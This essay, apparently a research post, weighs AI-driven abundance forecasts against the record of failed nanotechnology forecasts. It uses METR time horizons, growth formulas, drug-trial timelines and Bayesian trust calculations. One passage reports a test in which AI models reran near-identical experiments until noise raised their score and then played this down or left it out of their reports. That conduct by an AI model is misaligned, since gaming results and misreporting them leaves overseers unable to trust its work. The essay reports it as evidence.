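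The November update is based mainly on METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration due to AI. From this, Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. METR wouldn't be surprised by a total speedup anywhere from 1.3 to 3, which by the same reasoning would put AI's contribution between about 1.2 and 2.4. The estimate is useful evidence, but it is uncertain and covers only one company.

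To its credit, the group publishes and explains its revisions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* records that Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier in 2026. Kurzweil has kept his date for human-level AI since 1999. He may turn out to be right, but because he hasn't revised the date, outsiders have little idea what evidence would change his mind.

The slower forecasters have also been surprised. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used Claude to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, which Armstrong and Sotala had once used as their example of a problem whose solution nobody could date. The proof is in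 Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). One early success doesn't refute a 60 percent forecast, but it is a reason not to assume that the panel's dates are the safe choice.

### The seven habits today

The tables below cover the six forecasters, starting with those who lead AI companies' research on science and general-purpose models. "Yes" means a forecast shows the habit, not that it is wrong.

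| Habit | Amodei | Altman | Hassabis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics to a date | No. He treats physics as a limit on speed. | No. He argues from recent progress in AI. | No. He argues from AI's successes in science. |
| Measuring one thing, forecasting another | Partly. He moves from AI to medicine but names other inputs. | Yes. Progress in software supports a forecast about energy. | Partly. He cites protein prediction but calls it one part of drug development. |
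| Lost conditions | Yes. The November date omits powerful AI. | Partly. "Good governance" is missing from his closing promise. | No. He keeps his "maybe". |
| Long chain as one step | Partly. He discusses the steps but gives no odds. | Yes. One sentence covers mines, trucks, factories and chip plants. | Yes. "Disease" covers thousands of separate problems. |
| Fixed route | No. He expects many independent discoveries. | Partly. Robots provide most of the physical growth. | No. He expects AI to help across the sciences. |
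| Self-copying machines | Only as software, which is cheap to copy. | Yes. Robots make more robots. | No. His forecast doesn't need them. |
| Forecasting one's own cause | Yes. He made the latest forecast while selling shares. | Yes. OpenAI sells the intelligence. | Yes. He also runs a drug-design company. |

| Habit | Musk | Kurzweil | Hadshar and Davidson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics to a date | No. He offers no argument from physics. | Partly. Physics supports his nanobots, and computing trends date them. | No. They use biology to show what is possible but give no year. |
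| Measuring one thing, forecasting another | Yes. Progress in AI stands in for the price of everything. | Yes. Computing still sets most of his dates. | Partly. They apply experience curves to machines nobody has built. |
| Lost conditions | No. He says that AI and robotics must keep improving. | No. His dates had no conditions to lose. | No. They state that AI must first automate mental work. |
| Long chain as one step | Yes. Optional work also requires a way to share the income. | Yes. His nanobots still need many inventions. | No. They examine three stages separately. |
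| Fixed route | Yes. Humanoid robots do the work. | Yes. Nanobots are still his route to much longer lives. | Partly. The fastest stage needs nanotechnology. |
| Self-copying machines | Yes. He expects robots to build robots. | Partly. Cheap nanobots would probably require them. | Yes. Growth comes from factories that build factories. |
| Forecasting one's own cause | Yes. Tesla is developing the robots. | Yes. He has promoted these ideas for decades. | Partly. They sell no product but work on this subject. |

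The reliance on self-copying is less worrying than it was for nanofactories, because factories and robots already exist. But a robot that can assemble another robot from delivered parts can do far less than one that can also run the mines, refineries and chip plants needed to make those parts. Altman allows for this by supposing that people build the first million humanoid robots "the old-fashioned way". If their number then doubled every year, it would reach a billion in ten years, or in thirty if each doubling took three years.

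### Working through the end of disease

Amodei's medical forecast is the best one to take apart because his essay supplies most of the steps.

| Step | Measured or assumed? |
|---|---|
| 1. Powerful AI arrives | The trend in AI is measured; the level required is assumed |
| 2. Major biological discoveries come ten times as often | Assumed |
| 3. They lead to treatments that work extremely well | Assumed |
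| 4. Trials confirm each treatment in about a year | Assumed, with COVID vaccines as the precedent |
| 5. Nearly everyone who needs the treatments gets them | Assumed, though doctors usually adopt effective drugs |
| 6. The diseases almost disappear | Assumed, with a measured decline in cancer deaths |

For the second step, Amodei estimates that biology makes about one major discovery a year, such as a new way to edit genes or read DNA, and that these discoveries account for more than half of its progress. He thinks better researchers could make them much faster, because the same few people often make several and some could have been made earlier. For example, biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes.

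That is a reasonable argument for some acceleration, but the factor of ten is a guess. Looking back at successful discoveries also makes the delays seem more avoidable than they were, because it leaves out the promising ideas that would have wasted 25 years. Amodei acknowledges that the mathematicians and physicists who moved into biology over the past 30 years didn't transform it as people had hoped.

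His cancer trend falls short of his cancer forecast. He writes that death rates have fallen by about 2 percent a year for decades, and that reductions of 95 percent or more seem possible. After n years at that pace, the share of the original death rate remaining is:

0.98ⁿ

After 50 years the rate would be 64 percent lower, and after 100 years it would be 87 percent lower. A 95 percent reduction would take 148 years, or about 15 if everything ran ten times faster. Some of the past decline also came from people giving up smoking, which faster laboratory work wouldn't speed up. To reach 95 percent within ten years, AI would have to do more than speed up the past trend tenfold.

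The fourth step is where the date is most exposed. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, four of them before human trials and six during them. If AI made the first part ten times faster and left the trials alone, development would take:

4/10 + 6 = 6.4 years

The whole process would be only about 1.6 times faster. Amodei replies that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect a benefit. COVID vaccines worked very well and won approval in nine months. He also points out that many projects can run in parallel.

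Working in parallel produces more drugs but doesn't shorten the wait for each one. If powerful AI arrived at the start of 2028 and each generation of treatments took 6.4 years, the first would be ready in mid-2034 and a second that learned from it in late 2040, so only the first would meet the November 2036 deadline. If trials took a year, as Amodei hopes, each generation would take 1.4 years and six would fit. He expects researchers to need "a few tries", so his forecast depends heavily on trials being that short.

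Vaccines are a favourable precedent because many unvaccinated volunteers catch the disease within months during a pandemic, but Alzheimer's develops over decades. The A4 prevention trial began enrolling people in 2014 and treated them for about four and a half years. Its results, released in 2023, showed that the drug hadn't worked. A reliable early sign of the disease could shorten such trials, but researchers would first have to show that changing the sign prevents the dementia.

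TechSpot reports that doctors raised the same objection about long trials. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, called the ten-year goal impossible. His claim goes further than the evidence, as Smalley's "never" did. Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, has a more concrete complaint. Ramesh reports that Vertex evaluated about 50 AI companies using a database of 10,000 compounds, and that none had independently produced a working drug. This is a good reason to doubt present claims, though it doesn't test the much stronger AI that Amodei assumes. Most of Anthropic's own drug research is still preclinical.

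The largest uncertainty is when powerful AI will arrive. Counting Amodei's 5 to 10 years from 2027 gives 2032 to 2037, while counting from the superforecasters' 2047 gives 2052 to 2057. Accepting the earlier date is a reason to concentrate on trials. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be one to two years away or "considerably further out", but the investor video left out the second possibility.

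### Modest or explosive growth?

The economist Daron Acemoglu made the best-known modest forecast in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He estimated that AI would profitably take over or assist with about 4.6 percent of the economy's tasks within ten years, cutting their cost by an average of 14.4 percent. The gain in productivity is the product of the two:

0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066

That is 0.66 percent over the decade, which would be hard to notice in a year's growth figures. The method is transparent, and it shows that impressive technology can have small effects if it touches few tasks. But his inputs describe the AI of the early 2020s. If AI halved the cost of half of all tasks, the same formula would give 25 percent. The formula also leaves out new products and scientific discoveries, where Amodei and Hassabis expect the largest gains.

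Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that even very capable AI will take decades to transform the economy. They count electricity as a "normal" technology too, so the term doesn't mean that AI's effects will be trivial. Factories gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came when owners redesigned their buildings and working methods around many small motors, which took about 40 years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous, because organisations have to learn from experience and satisfy regulators.

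Software development provides an early example of such a bottleneck. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarises a study in which AI agents wrote more code, but the amount of finished software did not increase because people still had to review the code.

Turner (2026), in *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology*, contrasts the view of AI as a normal technology with Anthropic's share prospectus, which describes the company's ambitions to cure diseases. In *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026), Anthropic suggests that AI could produce growth "on a scale the modern world hasn't seen".

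People who expect explosive growth reply that electricity couldn't redesign a factory, whereas sufficiently capable AI could. It could also staff new companies from the start, without waiting for old ones to reorganise. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of the research group Epoch AI reviewed the arguments in 2023 and found growth around ten times today's rate plausible if AI could replace nearly all human labour. At present, an economy that builds more machines eventually runs short of workers to use them. If machines could do all the work, that limit would disappear, and in the simplest model:

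growth rate = s × A − d

Here s is the share of output that goes into building more machines, A is the yearly output from each dollar of machines, and d is the share of machines that wears out each year. If s is 50 percent, A is $1 and d is 10 percent, the economy grows by 40 percent a year. If each dollar of machines produces only 30 cents a year, the economy grows by 5 percent. To double every year, as in Hadshar and Davidson's second stage, each dollar of machines would have to produce about $2.20 a year. So even full automation produces explosive growth only if robots are cheap compared with what they make.

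Partial automation has a ceiling. Suppose the economy needs every kind of work in fixed proportions, AI does a share a of it for nothing, and everyone moves to the rest. Output can then rise by a factor of at most:

1 / (1 − a)

With 80 percent automated, output could grow at most fivefold. Spread over twenty years, that is about 8 percent a year, far above Acemoglu's forecast but well below explosive growth. At 95 percent the limit is twentyfold, and it disappears only at 100 percent. This is Baumol's argument about string quartets applied to the whole economy. The two sides can agree about what AI will do to most jobs and still disagree enormously about growth, because growth depends on whether the last few percent are automated.

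Amodei falls between the two camps. He is less confident about growth than about medicine because economies involve more human constraints. He calls 20 percent annual growth in developing countries a "dream scenario" and calculates that it would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per person in 5 to 10 years. At that rate, income per person would take slightly more than ten years to rise from his starting figure of $2,000 to China's level of about $13,000, or about twelve years after allowing for population growth.

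Explosive growth alone wouldn't deliver Musk's universal high income. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh modelled the transition in 2024 and found that wages can collapse even as output soars if AI learns to do everything people can do, but can keep rising if there are always harder tasks left for humans. Hanson reached a similar conclusion about emulated workers in 1994. Musk's forecast depends on governments taxing robot owners and sharing the proceeds, and he hasn't said when that would happen.

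## How much should the old record count against today's forecasts?

The failed forecasts of the 2000s are a good reason to doubt that medicine, energy and manufacturing will change on schedule. They are a much weaker reason to doubt that AI will keep improving, because AI already exists, is heavily funded and has a record of measured progress that the nanofactory never had.

The failed forecasts of the 2000s are weaker evidence against today's forecasts than their number suggests. Still, anyone who planned around the old forecasts has good reason to hesitate over the new ones, because they sound similar. Kurzweil still forecasts medical nanobots, with later dates. Amodei expects the end of most diseases, Altman expects abundant energy, and Hadshar and Davidson describe tiny machines that copy themselves. Several of these forecasters also reason from computing to medicine or manufacturing,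 as Kurzweil did in 2005.

### How many misses are there?

CRN's three missed dates and Yudkowsky's forecast of nanotechnology by 2010 were all about the same machine, so they aren't four separate failures. The forecasters also read one another's work, so even their forecasts about different technologies could go wrong for the same reason.

Statisticians have a simple formula for how many independent observations a group of related ones is worth:

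effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of forecasts and r is the average correlation between their results, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always succeed or fail together. With ten misses and a correlation of 0.5:

10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 1.8

If the correlation between such misses is 0.5, ten of them count as about two independent ones. Collecting more hardly helps, since twenty would count as 1.9 and no number of misses could count as more than two. Nobody has measured the correlation, so 0.5 is a guess. At 0.2, ten misses would count as 3.6.

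### What two misses should do to a reader's trust

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 60 percent chance that a certain forecaster is good and a 40 percent chance that he is poor. Good forecasters are right 70 percent of the time and poor ones 20 percent. The forecaster then misses twice, independently. A good forecaster would do that 9 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.3) and a poor one 64 percent (0.8 × 0.8). By Bayes' rule, the chance that he is good is now:

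(0.6 × 0.09) / (0.6 × 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.64) = 0.17

The reader's trust has fallen from 60 percent to 17 percent. But the result depends heavily on how far apart good and poor forecasters are. If good ones are right only half the time and poor ones 30 percent of the time, two misses are much less revealing:

| | Large difference in skill | Small difference in skill |
|---|---|---|
| Good forecasters are right | 70% | 50% |
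| Poor forecasters are right | 20% | 30% |
| Trust before the misses | 60% | 60% |
| Trust after two misses | 17% | 43% |
| Chance the next forecast is right, before | 50% | 42% |
| Chance the next forecast is right, after | 29% | 39% |

The second column is closer to Arb Research's scores for the science fiction writers, which ranged from about a third to just under half. Luu's stricter scores look closer to the first column. A reader who has no view on which scorer to believe should lower the chance by between 3 and 21 percentage points.

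The calculation also concerns only one forecaster, and of the people now making prominent forecasts of abundance, only Kurzweil made the earlier ones. Amodei and Altman didn't forecast nanofactories, so the old misses count against them only to the extent that they reason in the same way. If a reader thinks there is an even chance that the lesson applies to them, the estimate falls from 50 percent to about 40, instead of to 29.

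Some recent AI forecasts have instead predicted too little progress. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast how long a software task AI would be able to complete half the time by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a range from 15 to 40. Less than two months later she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that this already felt "much too conservative", because a new model had been measured at about 12 hours. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up AI research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR then estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. Anyone who had pushed every AI forecast later because the nanofactory forecasts failed would have made these errors worse.

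### What is different about AI

Funding is the simplest difference. Freitas wanted about $900 million for a nanofactory and got almost none of it on schedule. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) reports in *Financing the AI Buildout* that capital spending by five large technology companies should exceed $800 billion in 2026. At that rate, they spend the amount Freitas wanted about every ten hours. Not all of the money goes to AI, but if the AI forecasts fail, lack of effort won't be a plausible explanation.

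AI's progress is also measured, most prominently by METR's time horizons. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the length of task AI can complete with a 50% success rate is doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours. That is close to Cotra's original median. But METR used new and harder tasks, so it is too early to say whether her January forecast or her correction was better.

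The trend has held up well under checking. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time never changed by as much as 10 percent. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at the current pace an error that size would move a forecast by only about four months.

A bigger problem is that a tenfold increase in task length doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take a person half an hour were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Extending time horizons from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending them from 30 minutes to 5 hours. But difficulty does rise steadily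 beyond half an hour, which is where current models are.

The tasks are also tidier than real work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents, working without help, complete 46 percent of research tasks that last two to four hours, far fewer than we would expect from a 27-hour horizon. They fail 75 percent of complex tasks that involve writing the code that runs OpenAI's models.

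Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates of AI's horizon, the length of task it completes 80 percent of the time. Horizons estimated from benchmarks are 33 times longer than those OpenAI measured on its own work, and 41 times longer than Google's. If the real-work horizon also doubled every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap would be a delay of about 18 months. Naam finds that it grew far more slowly between June and October, so the delay could be longer. But the 80 percent threshold exaggerates the gap if some of the tasks were impossible. If a quarter of them were, no AI could reach 80 percent.

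How well AI does a task also depends on whether a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can automatically reward a model for correct answers. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

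### Would AI remove the bottlenecks itself?

The best argument for giving the old record less weight is that the forecasts of the 2000s failed because there were too few researchers, and that AI will fix this shortage. Very few people worked on brain emulation or the nanofactory. A million AI systems as good as the best scientists could work on every neglected problem at once, and they might find a way around a bottleneck that had stopped everyone else.

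Armstrong and Sotala's distinction between "grind" and "insight" makes the reply stronger. Their example of an insight whose timing nobody could predict was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge has since produced using Claude. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's recent work on another Millennium Prize problem, about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, as a sign that AI is speeding up research. If enough computing can produce insight on demand, insight becomes a kind of grind, and forecasters can put dates on it.

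But mathematics is almost entirely thinking, and most of the abundance forecasts also need other things:

| What limits the step | Examples | What better AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | Proving theorems, designing molecules | Nearly everything |
| Experiments | Growing cells, treating patients | How many are needed, more than how long each one takes |
| Construction | Chip plants, power lines | The design and, with good robots, the labour |
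| Energy | Running data centres and factories | Efficiency, though new plants still have to be built |
| Permission | Drug approval, planning consent | The paperwork, while people still make the decision |

Freitas's plan for a nanofactory was meant to take 16 years. If half of that time was thinking and AI did it instantly, eight years would remain. To shorten the plan further, AI would have to reduce the number of experiments. A team that needs 100 rounds of testing would finish five times sooner if better designs cut that to 20, even if each round took as long as before. People who expect very fast progress are counting on AI to make this kind of reduction, and it is possible to test whether it does.

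In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe such a test. They gave each of two models 3,000 hours on graphics processors to invent a better way of training AI, and compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol got 35 percent of the human method's improvement on a generous reading, and 15 percent after allowing for how much its own method slowed training. Claude Fable 5 got no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until random variation produced a better score, rather than using the experiments to learn, and they played this down or left it out of their reports. Newer models that already knew the human method still couldn't fully reproduce its results.

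This was one task, and Owen and Bye describe recent progress as exceptionally fast. Still, these models wasted experiments, which is direct evidence on the point that matters. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* similarly concludes from two case studies that agents make progress where success is easy to verify but can't yet do research whose goal is less clear.

By contrast, Mowshowitz reports that METR's investigation of Anthropic found no bottleneck that would stop AI research from accelerating further. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company's researchers are writing code faster and running more experiments, but OpenAI doesn't expect overall progress to keep pace, because AI research has "many potential bottlenecks". METR had much better access than most outsiders, but its evidence is hard to assess. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at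 Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help competitors.

Ho and Whitfill argue that the whole debate about AI speeding up its own development depends on weaker data than most people realise, and that the best remedy is to run experiments. They seem to be right. Even if METR is correct, AI research is an unusually favourable case, because its experiments run on computers and don't have to wait for patients to recover, as medical trials often do.

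AI can already choose laboratory experiments for robots to carry out. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had cut the cost of making a protein by 40 percent, using six rounds of tests and more than 36,000 reactions. The reactions were quick to run because they took place outside living cells, but a new treatment for a chronic disease is harder to test.

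Drug trials clearly show the difference between thinking and testing. Insilico Medicine used AI to find a new target for a fatal lung disease and design a drug for it, reaching a candidate in about 18 months. Getting from the first human dose to the results of a mid-stage trial took another three years, though that trial lasted only 12 weeks and had 71 patients. In a 2024 review, Madura Jayatunga and colleagues found that 21 of 24 molecules discovered with AI had passed the first phase of trials, which mainly tests safety. That is better than usual, but only four of ten had passed the second phase, which tests whether a drug works, and that is about average. The numbers are small and the drugs came from much weaker AI than today's. But if AI is going to shorten trials by designing drugs that work far better, as Amodei hopes, the improvement should show up in second-phase results.

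Construction and energy may slow AI itself. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre campus costs about $41 billion, and that the American building programme will require $10.3 trillion of investment between 2025 and 2032. Reliable power, transmission lines and suitable sites now matter as much to AI's expansion as better models and chips. If AI needs more power stations before it is capable enough to remove bottlenecks, that progress will have to wait until they are built.

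So the reply is convincing for mathematics and fairly convincing for software, but for medicine and industry it is still a hope. The more a forecast depends on steps other than thinking, the more the old record should count against it.

### What the economy shows so far

AI has raised economic output mostly because companies are spending so much on it. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate that US output would be about 0.3 percent smaller without the data centre boom. Spending was 1.3 percent of output above its earlier trend, but about three-quarters of that went on imports, mainly computers. Adding the rise in the stock market, which encourages people to spend, brings the total to 0.6 percent. Furman left out any gains in productivity, which he considers "debatable and not large".

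Productivity, or how much people can produce in an hour, is the important figure for anyone hoping for abundance. In the third quarter of 2026, American output per hour was 2.4 percent higher than a year before, according to Mutikani (2026), in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*. That is slightly above the average of about 2.1 percent since the Second World War. Growth in the quarter alone was much faster, at an annual rate of 4.9 percent, but quarterly figures vary too much to show a trend.

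Using mostly data available by June, Carollo and other Federal Reserve economists concluded that AI's effect on overall productivity was small and that the recent improvement had mainly begun before generative AI spread. They also found that demand from data centres had raised the prices of inputs such as memory chips, and that software had become more expensive. Together these increases were large enough to push up general inflation.

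Data centres may also be crowding out other building. Factory construction fell by 22 percent over the past year, by Furman's figures. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, reports that housing investment fell too, as data centres squeezed out home building. High interest rates and other causes also play a part, but the immediate effect of the boom has been to make ordinary goods more expensive, the opposite of what abundance would do.

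None of this refutes the forecasts. Amodei, Altman and Musk all place their largest gains in the future, and electricity took decades to transform factories. Both Acemoglu and the believers in explosive growth would have expected ordinary productivity growth in 2026. But because economic data doesn't yet support the forecasts, the case for them must rest on evidence about AI.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) suggest in *We tried to automate Epoch* why capable AI has had so little effect. They graded models on everyday work at Epoch AI, their own organisation, such as graphic design and planning research. The best two averaged 65 percent of the marks. In many jobs, a report that is two-thirds right still needs a person to find and fix the rest, which can take nearly as long as writing it. The gains could therefore arrive quite suddenly, once models are reliable enough to work unsupervised. In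 Epoch AI's November results, Claude Fable 5.2 reached about 82 percent, though no model met the full standard on any task.

### Adjusting a forecast stage by stage

A reader who wants to use the old record shouldn't multiply every date by the same number. It is better to work through the forecast in pieces:

1. Write the forecast as a series of stages, with the time the forecaster allows for each. Keep any conditions.
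2. Decide what limits each stage: thinking, experiments, construction, energy or permission.
3. Look for old cases with the same kind of limit and a similar starting point. A technology that factories already make is a poor guide to one that nobody has built.
4. If there are good matches, multiply the time by their delay ratios. Count several ratios from one project as one.
5. If there are none, leave the central estimate alone and widen the range.
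6. Add up the stages that have to follow one another, and let the others overlap.

Delay ratios tend to be too low for finished milestones, because they leave out the projects that never finished, and are only minimums for unfinished ones. Part of a delay may also have nothing to do with the difficulty of the work. CBN's first carbon structures took 3.8 times as long as Freitas's 2007 interview suggested, but only 1.4 to 1.8 times as long counting from when the company was set up or got its government money. The lower figures are the right ones for a drug company that already has its funding.

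Suppose a forecaster promises in December 2026 that a cure for some disease will be widely available in nine years:

| Stage | Forecast | Closest old cases | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI becomes good enough | 2 years | AI milestones, which have come both early and late | 1–4 years |
| It finds a treatment that works in the laboratory | 2 years | CBN's carbon placement after funding: ratio 1.4–1.8 | 2.8–3.6 years |
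| Trials and approval | 3 years | Ordinary drug trials, about 6 years | 3–6 years |
| Production and distribution | 2 years | None close enough | 2–3 years |
| Total | 9 years | | 8.8–16.6 years |

The cure would arrive between late 2035 and the middle of 2043. That range leaves out the chance that the treatment never works, but it is otherwise too wide, because all four stages are unlikely to go equally well or equally badly. Multiplying the whole nine years by 3.8 would have given 34 years, mostly because it would have assumed that the forecaster had to wait for money.

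The comparison in the second row is the weakest. Placing carbon atoms has little in common with curing a disease, except that both require a team to get something working in a laboratory for the first time. A record of how long drug discovery usually takes would be a better guide.

The ranges should change as evidence comes in. These indicators cover different kinds of bottleneck:

| Indicator | Latest figure | What would support faster forecasts |
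|---|---|---|
| Human research advances that AI can match without having seen them | 15% of the improvement in one test | Matching several, with honest reports |
| AI-designed tests that METR's staff find useful | None | Regular use |
| Task length at 80% success on real work inside AI companies | About 12 minutes at OpenAI, from Naam's ratios | Doubling as fast as the benchmarks |
| Drugs discovered with AI that pass the second phase of trials | 4 of 10 by 2024 | A rate well above 40% in a large sample |
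| US data centre capacity | 183 gigawatts due by 2032, by Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate | Power and construction on schedule |
| US output per hour | Up 2.4% in a year | Several years above 3% |

Epoch AI has also proposed a list of more than sixty tasks involved in AI research, each rated from 0 to 5 for how far AI can automate it. The ratings are the organisation's own judgements, but repeating them every few months would show which tasks AI isn't getting better at. An average rating could hide a task that AI can't do, and that one task may hold up all the others.
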